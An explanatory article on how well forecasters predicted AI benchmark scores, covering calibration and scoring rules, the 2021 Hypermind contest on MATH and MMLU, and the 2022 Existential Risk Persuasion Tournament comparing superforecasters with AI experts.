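# How well forecasters predict AI benchmark progress, and how to word the questions

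## What is a forecast of a benchmark score, and what makes it well calibrated?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. FrontierMath, for example, consists of problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score that any eligible system has reached by a given date. Since 2021, researchers have asked AI experts, skilled generalists and the public to predict such scores months or years ahead, because a prediction of a score on a stated date can be checked, unlike a general claim about AI progress.

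Suppose forecasters have to predict the state of the art on a benchmark as of 31 December. The answer is the highest score any single system has reached by then, so weaker models released later cannot lower it, but one company's release on 30 December can raise it by many points. The answer also depends on the resolution criteria, the written rules that specify which systems are eligible, how many attempts they may make, and whose measurement is final. If the rules accept only published results, a better model that a company is still testing in private does not count.

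### Medians, intervals and distributions

The simplest forecast is a single number, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. For this reason, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, prefer probabilistic forecasts, which spread probability over all the possible outcomes. A yes/no question, such as "Will any system reach 80%?", needs only one probability. For a numerical question, the forecast is a distribution, often written as a function F(x), the probability that the score will be x or lower.

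Few people can draw a whole probability distribution by hand, so surveys usually collect a few points on it. The median, or 50th percentile, is the value the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The 25th and 75th percentiles mark the ends of an interval that should contain the outcome half the time. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collected these three percentiles through LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey.

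In LEAP, the "median expert" forecast a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030. Each expert gave a 50th percentile, and 75% was the median of those answers. This figure doesn't show how unsure each expert was or how much the experts disagreed (23% of them put their own median at 90% or more). Across the survey's questions, these two sources of uncertainty contributed about equally to the total spread. A group whose medians are close together may therefore still be very unsure of the answer.

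### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. For yes/no questions, an evaluator can check this by gathering all the forecasts near 70% and seeing whether about 70% of those events happened, then doing the same at 10%, 20% and so on. On a plot of observed frequency against stated probability, the points should lie near the diagonal. If only half of the events that a forecaster rated at 90% happen, the forecaster is overconfident. A single question can rarely show miscalibration, since an event with a 10% chance does sometimes happen.

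To check the calibration of numerical forecasts, an evaluator finds the percentile of each forecast distribution at which the actual score fell. If a forecaster gave a 90% chance to a score of 62 or lower, and the score was 62, the outcome fell at the 90th percentile. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the forecaster gave only three percentiles, including the 25th and 75th, a quarter of the outcomes should fall below the 25th, half between the 25th and the 75th, and a quarter above the 75th.

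Bosse and colleagues explain that outcomes piled up at both extremes of the forecast distributions mean the forecasts were too narrow, a hump in the middle means they were too wide, and a slope towards one side usually means bias. In AI forecasting, the high side is the one to watch. An underprediction is an outcome that shows more progress than the forecaster's median, or than most of the stated distribution. A single underprediction is not a fault, since half of all outcomes should beat the median, but a long run of them suggests bias.

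Poor forecasters can also pass the percentile check. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed this by simulating 10,000 predictions, with the conditions behind the outcome changing each time. One forecaster knew the current conditions and used them. Another ignored them and always issued the same wide distribution, based on the long-run record. A third gave each task at random to one of three students, one who guessed too high, one who guessed too low and one whose range was too wide. All three forecasters produced nearly flat percentile charts. On AI benchmarks, someone who knew nothing about this year's models could pass by quoting the historical spread of scores. Someone whose forecasts were too low on coding and too high on mathematics could also pass.

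Forecasts are therefore judged on a second quality, sharpness, which is how concentrated their distributions are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues give a workable yardstick from weather forecasting. They count a method as sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast based on past climate.

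### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number that reflects both qualities. In the versions below, the number is a penalty, so lower is better. The most important property of a scoring rule is being proper, which means that forecasters expect their lowest penalty when they report what they really believe (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

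For a yes/no question, let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is

(p − y)²

A forecaster who believes the chance is q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of that expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports what they believe, p = q. If the penalty were the plain distance, |p − y|, the forecaster could do better by exaggerating. Someone who believes in a 70% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

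An uninformed answer of 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25 on this scale, which *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses to compare human and AI forecasters. Other studies double the score, so the worst possible score is 2 and a 50% answer earns 0.5. Brier scores from different studies can be compared only after checking which scale each study uses.

The logarithmic score is

−ln(p*)

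where p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. On a numerical question the density of the distribution at the actual value takes its place. The two rules differ most at the extremes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that a forecaster who calls something impossible, and then sees it happen, can recover under the Brier score but never under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is infinite.

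The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is for numerical questions:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here y is the actual score, and the term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for the yes/no question "Will the score be x or lower?" over every possible x. The result is in the same units as the forecast, here percentage points. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute difference between that number and y.

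An invented example shows the rules at work. Two forecasters both expect a benchmark score of 50%. Both use a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, but the narrow forecast has a standard deviation of 5 points and the wide one of 15. The actual score is 70%. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ the integral has an exact solution, which appears with its sign reversed in *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024):

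CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], with z = (y − μ)/σ

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density. The narrow forecast missed by 4 standard deviations (z = 4) and the wide one by 1.33. The table also gives the scores for an unsurprising result of 52%.

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Central 90% interval | 42 to 58 | 25 to 75 |
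| Result 70%: percentile | above 99.99 | 91 |
| Result 70%: logarithmic score | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Result 70%: CRPS | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| Result 52%: percentile | 66 | 55 |
| Result 52%: logarithmic score | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Result 52%: CRPS | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Both forecasters' medians were 20 points too low. Under either rule, the wide forecast scores better than the narrow one if the result is the surprising 70%, but worse if it is 52%. The penalty for the surprise depends on the rule. If 52% and 70% were the only possible results, the narrow forecast would have the better average CRPS as long as 70% came up less than about one time in three. For it to have the better average logarithmic score, 70% would have to come up less than about one time in seven. The wide forecast also scores better on a yes/no version of the question. Asked whether the score would reach 65%, the narrow forecaster would have said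 0.1% and the wide one 16%, for Brier scores of 0.997 and 0.708 (lower is better).

The choice of scoring rule can therefore decide which forecaster scores best. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. In a football example from Bosse and colleagues, two forecasters both put 35% on the number of goals actually scored in a match, but one spread the rest over nearby numbers and the other over distant ones. Their logarithmic scores are identical, but the first has the better CRPS. Quantities with large numbers dominate an average CRPS, so it makes little sense to pool percentages with, say, task lengths in minutes. Surveys that collect only a few percentiles can use the weighted interval score, a close relative of the CRPS that adds a penalty for the width of each interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it.

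### Who makes the forecasts

Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of the field, here AI, regardless of their forecasting record. For LEAP, they listed about 4,000 highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, of whom 280 completed at least one survey. The full panel of 339 also includes people whom invitees recommended. People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who don't. Among LEAP's respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism (a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world), compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up a smaller share of respondents than of the lists. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that the results barely changed.

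Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The name comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored in the 2010s. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators gave it to the most accurate 2% of participants in a given year. A company, Good Judgment Inc., has since added the best performers from its public website to the group. LEAP invited 67 superforecasters and has 60. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. Superforecasters spend some of that time on the detailed rules that affect how a question resolves. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave only a 2% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help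 to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027, mainly because two years must pass after publication before the prize committee accepts a solution.

Surveys differ most in how they pay forecasters. Many earlier surveys of AI experts paid people for taking part, regardless of accuracy. LEAP ties rewards to proper scoring rules, which gives panelists a reason to report their real beliefs, at least on questions that resolve soon enough for them to be paid.

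Anyone can join an open forecasting crowd such as Metaculus, which scores forecasts with a logarithmic rule, or Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score. The usual reward is a place in the rankings. LEAP's 1,400 members of the public are mostly engaged participants from the institute's earlier studies, rather than an open crowd. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Manifold don't need a scoring rule. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and a contract worth $1 that trades at 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. A trader who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. This works poorly when few people trade. Karger and colleagues chose actively traded market questions for *ForecastBench* because those tend to be better questions.

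### Why AI questions test calibration weakly

Every check described so far needs many outcomes, and AI benchmarks supply few. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten independent events will still see five or fewer of them happen about 15% of the time. A bigger panel does not help, because if 339 experts predict one score, there is still only one outcome to check their forecasts against.

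The outcomes are also not independent. Karger and colleagues point out that whether the US stock market reaches a record high is probably unrelated to whether Spain wins the next World Cup, but closely related to whether the US enters a recession. Scores on different AI benchmarks are more like the stock market and a recession. A training method that improves step-by-step reasoning can raise scores in mathematics, science and programming within the same year, and a forecaster who did not expect it will make forecasts that are too low for all three.

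This changes what a set of misses is worth as evidence. Say that four benchmark scores all land above a forecaster's 75th percentile. If the four were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have that much bad luck once in 256 times. If one advance drove all four together, it would happen about one time in four, which is hardly evidence of anything. More generally, for estimating an average, n outcomes that all have correlation ρ with one another carry about as much information as

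n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), that comes to 1.9.

Bosse and colleagues, whose examples come from epidemic forecasting, advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied work for this reason. When comparing forecasters, they suggest first averaging the scores within any group of forecasts that might share a cause, such as all those made on one date. Under this approach, a year's worth of AI benchmark questions may count for little more than a single observation. Forecasters whose predictions were all too low in one year may have been badly calibrated, or may have missed a single surprise that a sound forecaster would also have missed. Misses in the same direction over several years, from different causes, are much harder to attribute to luck.

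## How far off were the first forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four dates. Two questions about computing power brought the total to $30,000, of which $3,000 was for the 2022 round and $12,000 for the 2025 round.

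MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, looked like the hardest benchmark. A model has to produce the final answer, and a program checks whether it is right. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) reported in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that models at the time scored 3.0% to 6.9%. They also gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One student who did not like mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%.

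MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports that crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5% and estimates that experts would score about 89.8%. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth benchmark, adversarial CIFAR-10, tests whether an image classifier still works on pictures altered to fool it.

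For MATH, the crowd's central forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 forecast was remarkably high, and was not sure his own range would have included 50%. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record on several platforms, also expected slower progress than the crowd did on MATH and MMLU. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because its problems were far too hard for any model.

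### The June 2022 results

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Result minus forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Of the four results, those for MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The other two were towards the edges of the crowd's distributions, but the crowd had given them a reasonable probability. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have at least two such misses about 5% of the time. The true figure is higher because MATH and MMLU both test language models, so their results are not independent.

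Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which the crowd overestimated progress. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because resistance to deliberate attack is a safety property, and it had improved more slowly than expected while capabilities had improved faster.

Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind announced in March 2022, set the MMLU record. It had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a quarter as many as DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, but scored 7.6 points higher. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla's score was already above the contest's forecast of 63.4% for June 2023. The crowd had expected this progress to take almost two years, but it took about seven months.

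### How Minerva reached 50.3% on MATH

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced it on 30 June 2022, the day of the contest's deadline. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. Google had not released the model to the public, but the rules required only that a paper or an official company channel report the score.

Minerva began as PaLM, Google's general language model. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics. They processed the pages to keep the formulas, which ordinary text-cleaning programs often strip out. They then showed the model four worked solutions before each new problem, which prompted it to write out its own steps. The model solved each problem many times (64 times for the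 largest version), and they took the most common final answer. This majority vote helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

The scores show how much the training and the voting each contributed:

| Model size (parameters) | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

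For the largest model, the extra training added about 25 points and the vote about 17. Model size mattered less. The smallest Minerva had less than a twentieth as many parameters as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but with the vote it scored twice what the crowd had predicted for the year's best system.

Much of the evidence published by 2021 gave even careful readers good reason to expect slow progress on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend in model size and calculated that a score of 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters, which they called impractical. The middle-sized Minerva model later passed 40% with about 6 × 10¹⁰. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out their steps before answering. Their paper did say that large gains would need new algorithms, and it reported that a model given extra mathematics exercises could match one 130 times its size, which hinted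 at the value of training data.

Some of the improvement on MATH was possible with existing models before anyone reported it. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, under the same conditions as Minerva, and it scored 19.1%. The best published score they could cite from earlier work was 6.9%. Published scores can therefore lag well behind what existing models can do, especially when few people have tried hard to raise them.

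If Google had published its result one day later, the best published score at the deadline would have been 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly 6 points too high. The underprediction would then have shown up in the next year's question instead, because the crowd's forecast for the following June was only 21%.

### The 2023 round

After the first results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts and published them in July 2022 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. They came from a one-hour exercise in which his research group listed possible sources of improvement. His first median for MATH was 71%. He raised it to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus crowd was at 74%, so his forecast and the crowd's are not fully independent.

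| Median forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | 21% | 63.4% |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt scored the forecasts a year later in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was surprising. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. Both did much better than Hypermind's crowd on MMLU, where the result was far outside Hypermind's distribution for the second year running. On MATH, he thought Hypermind had the best forecast of the three because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result. Overall, he ranked Hypermind last, below the experts and superforecasters of a separate 2022 tournament.

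Hypermind's MMLU forecast was too low even given what people knew at the time. Minerva was much better than Chinchilla at the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of MMLU. Steinhardt calculated that a model combining Minerva's scores on those subjects with Chinchilla's on the rest would score 74.2%, which was above Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% for a year later. He pointed this out publicly in July, and the forecasters had until 14 August to respond. By October another Google model, Flan-PaLM, had reached 75.2%.

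The good forecasts deserve some caution too. Both 2023 results came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had adapted to mathematics for the MATH score, so they are closer to one observation than two. Steinhardt also excluded a higher MATH score from the record-setting paper because it used training data that the rules did not allow. That score came from a better way of choosing among a model's answers, which improved performance by about 10%. Counting it would have put the MATH result above his median and Metaculus's instead of below them.

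These forecasters were looking less than a year ahead and had just seen Minerva, so their success doesn't show that they would have predicted Minerva itself. Lifland, who ranked ninth on Metaculus overall, finished 70th of 146 in Hypermind's 2022 round. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, he wrote that he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find after GPT-3 drew them to language models, and had given too little weight to how fast scores on new language benchmarks usually rise.

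### The 2024 and 2025 dates

Models passed the remaining MATH forecasts from 2021 at least two years early. Minerva passed the 31% forecast for June 2024 in June 2022, and GPT-4 had passed the 52% forecast for June 2025 by June 2023.

The size of the final miss is less certain because Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which used the contest's rules and dates, was still unresolved in October 2025. A separate question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), gives a good indication. It asked Metaculus forecasters for the best score by the start of 2025, and the answer was 94.8%. If that score also met the contest's rules, the forecast for June 2025 was at least 43 points too low, but people disagreed over whether models that used a calculator or ran code should count.

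Measured the same way, the forecasts Metaculus users made just after Minerva's release were much closer. In July 2022, their median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 88%, about 7 points below Barnett's figure. But such misses look small when scores are near 100%. They expected the best model to get 12% of the problems wrong in June 2025, and six months before then the best model was already getting only about 5% wrong.

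MATH and MMLU have since saturated, so neither can separate today's strong systems. Steinhardt's 2023 review scored only the forecasts for these two benchmarks. Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which the crowd had been too optimistic, and leaving it out makes the crowd's errors look more one-sided than they were in the contest's first year.

### Could the contest's design explain the misses?

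Lifland complained in 2021, before any results were in, that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecast could be. It capped the standard deviation at a level that varied by question, and it did not let forecasters add a long tail on one side. In his notes on MMLU, he asked why the maximum was so low. Forecasters who were more uncertain than the interface allowed them to express would have looked overconfident when the results came in.

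By a rough calculation, a wider bell-shaped forecast could reasonably have covered the 2022 MMLU result, but covering the MATH result would have taken a lopsided forecast with a long upper tail. The top of a bell curve's 90% interval is 1.645 standard deviations above the median. With the median unchanged, the interval would have included the MMLU result if the standard deviation had been at least 6.3 points, which is reasonable for a forecast ten months ahead. For MATH, the standard deviation would have had to be about 23 points, and a bell curve that wide, centred on 12.7%, puts nearly 30% of its probability on scores below zero.

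Lifland's own estimates agree with this. He thought there was a 40% chance that a freer interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, where he had not used the full width allowed, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The cap may have hurt the four-year forecasts more. The crowd's range for MATH in 2025 ran from about 40% to 60%, which is very narrow for a four-year forecast on a new benchmark. But the medians were also low, and a cap on width does not force forecasters to set them low.

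Low pay is a plausible reason for careless forecasts. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark over the four years. If Hypermind split the $3,000 for 2022, the first forecast date, evenly among the six questions, the average participant could expect only about $8 for each. The prize pool was also fixed, so the more one forecaster won, the less was left for the others, and Lifland noted that participants shared little of their reasoning.

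Better-paid forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026. Their software let them enter a distribution of any shape. Minerva reached about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast four years early. This is the best evidence that the MATH result was a real surprise, because neither low pay nor the interface can explain the error. Pay also does not easily explain why Hypermind did worse than Metaculus in 2023, because Metaculus forecasters usually compete only for a place in the rankings. One participant in the Hypermind contest suspected that its forecasters knew less about AI and that the current scores shown on the screen drew them towards low answers.

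A reader of Steinhardt's 2023 review asked whether Hypermind's figures still included predictions from 2021 that nobody had updated, which would have pulled the crowd's median down. Old forecasts could have affected only the later rounds, since the 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low from the start. But Hypermind's MATH median for 2023 could hardly have risen from 21% to 64.1% if most participants had left their old forecasts in place. For old forecasts to explain the MMLU miss, many participants must have updated their answers on MATH, where Minerva had just made news, but not on MMLU. That is possible, especially with little money at stake.

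## Did superforecasters or AI experts do better in the 2022 tournament?

Experts did better than superforecasters on AI questions, though both groups underestimated progress. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both findings come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Steinhardt compared with Hypermind's contest. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It mainly aimed to estimate the chance of catastrophes from nuclear war, pandemics and AI by 2100, but it also included dozens of shorter-term questions, some of them on MATH and MMLU.

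Only 32 of the 80 experts were AI specialists. Another 12 worked on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, and 15 studied long-run risks in general. The organisers say the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, but he interacted with only a small fraction of the participants. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

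### How the tournament worked

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and the organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). After a fourth stage, the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For numerical questions, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles (*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*).

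The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, including the AI benchmark questions for 2024. They could not do this for questions about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. They also rewarded written arguments that helped others forecast better.

Even so, participants may not have given these questions much attention. The tournament had 59 questions, and McCluskey recalls that the organisers asked participants to focus on at least 15 assigned ones and to look at more if they could. Another participant said that people were putting in less effort by the time superforecasters and experts met, because they had already spent months on the tournament.

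The extra months helped the superforecasters on MATH. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%, less than 5 points above what Minerva had already scored. Steinhardt, in *AI forecasting two years in*, attributed this to the superforecasters having missed the Minerva result, perhaps because they ran out of time. The experts' early forecasts were much higher, but they may have heard about Minerva sooner. By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, and one participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress.

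### The AI results

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scores the first 38 questions that resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes. QuALITY is a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
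|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The summary does not define the probability assigned to a score, but it probably means the probability of a score at least that high, since any exact score would have a probability close to zero under a wide distribution. On this reading, the QuALITY result did not surprise the experts, because it fell at about their 56th percentile. The MATH and MMLU results fell at their 79th and 75th percentiles, which is high but unremarkable. All three results fell between the superforecasters' 80th and 93rd percentiles, within their 90% intervals, so these misses were milder than those of Hypermind's crowd in 2022.

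The MATH figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Steinhardt reports that the experts' final forecast for 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. On a normal distribution with those percentiles, a 21.4% chance of a higher score corresponds to a result of about 87%. But Barnett's Metaculus question, which closed at the start of 2025, resolved at 94.8%. The tournament may have used an earlier cut-off or stricter rules. The 21.4% could also be an average of individual probabilities, which a few very high forecasts would raise more than they would a group median. Whatever the explanation, the experts gave the outcome more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

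At least one participant declined to forecast the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public. Such inside knowledge could have made the group's forecast look much better without showing any skill at prediction.

A year after the forecasts closed, the superforecasters' predictions already looked too low. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. The experts came closer to the 5% expected of a calibrated forecast, despite their narrower intervals, because their medians were higher.

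### Who expected Olympiad gold?

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for high school students. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had reached a gold-medal score before the 2025 contest. OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on 19 July 2025. Of the four outcomes, this one most surprised both the superforecasters and the AI experts. The systems that reached gold that year all failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest.

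In February 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, published forecasts of a very similar event. Each estimated the chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold by 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Christiano at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

Christiano's figure is almost the same as the tournament experts', and Yudkowsky's is about twice as high. Both made their forecasts before Minerva. The superforecasters had until the end of October to take Minerva into account, and still gave only 2.3%. The logarithmic penalty is 3.8 for the superforecasters' 2.3%, 2.5 for the experts' 8.6%, and at most 1.8 for Yudkowsky's forecast. Yudkowsky had less information than the superforecasters and gave a higher estimate, but one event cannot show that he is the better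 forecaster.

Later forecasts were much higher. Manifold users traded on the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, the price was 45% at one point and 82% at another. Google DeepMind had already announced a silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad. The price depended partly on the rules, because traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems after the contest. Christiano eventually ruled that only the 2025 contest would count.

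Metaculus forecasters predicted an AI gold medal at the International Math Olympiad slightly too late, but their questions had stricter conditions. At one point before OpenAI's system won gold, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* had a median of July 2026, with half of the probability between March 2025 and October 2028. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* had a median of November 2025, from only 15 forecasters. OpenAI's system was neither open-source nor publicly available, so its gold did not resolve either question.

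None of these crowds had to make a forecast in October 2022. Their forecasts show how quickly opinion moved once there was evidence, but not that Manifold or Metaculus users would have beaten the tournament's participants at forecasting two and a half years ahead.

### What are four surprises worth?

If the four AI outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them would be the product of their probabilities. For the superforecasters this is

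0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 3 in 100,000. For the experts it is about 2 in 1,000.

These numbers exaggerate how badly both groups did, because a product shrinks with every question added to it. Someone whose four medians were all exactly right would still get 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16. It is fairer to ask how often a calibrated forecaster would get a product this small or smaller. For four independent questions with product P, the answer is

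P × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6), where L = −ln P

This gives 0.8% for the superforecasters and 13% for the experts, if each probability is the chance of at least as much progress as occurred. The experts' results could easily be bad luck, even under the assumption that makes them look worst. The superforecasters' results would be hard to explain as bad luck if the questions were independent.

But the four outcomes were not independent, since all depended on better language models and two involved tests of mathematics. At the other extreme, if a single cause drove all four, the chance of all four happening would equal the chance of the least likely one, Olympiad gold. The table adds a case in between, which treats progress on each question as a bell curve and assumes an invented correlation of 0.5 between them.

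| Link between the outcomes | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' chance ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.003% | 0.2% | 65 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.4% | 3% | 7 |
| One cause for all four | 2.3% | 8.6% | 4 |

The last column shows roughly how strongly the results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. A factor of 65 would be close to decisive, but a factor of 4 should only shift the opinion of someone who began undecided. The right factor is probably nearer 4. Olympiad gold came later than the benchmark scores and needed long proofs rather than short answers, so it adds some evidence, but less than an unrelated event would.

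The four outcomes also cover only some of the tournament's AI questions. On another, about the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million. Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2023 that, according to a leak, GPT-4 had already cost $63 million to train. This is another underprediction, but it is hardly separate from the others, because higher spending is one reason models improved.

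### The other subjects

Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of individual performance, and was not statistically significant. If the experts did better on AI, the superforecasters presumably did better on other topics.

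Climate technology is one place where they did. Both groups expected too much progress, and the experts' medians were further off:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

For carbon capture, the superforecasters' forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' 60 times.

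Specialists in both fields expected faster change than the generalists did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This suggests that part of the AI experts' success may have come from optimism about the pace of their own field, which happened to be right, rather than from a better understanding of benchmarks. The climate evidence is thin, since it covers only two measures and the experts included only nine climate specialists, but it does count against the idea that forecasters are too cautious about technology in general.

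Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants did not beat two very simple methods. One is a "no-change" forecast, in which a quantity stays at its latest known value and a rare event does not happen. The other is trend extrapolation, in which a quantity keeps changing at its recent rate.

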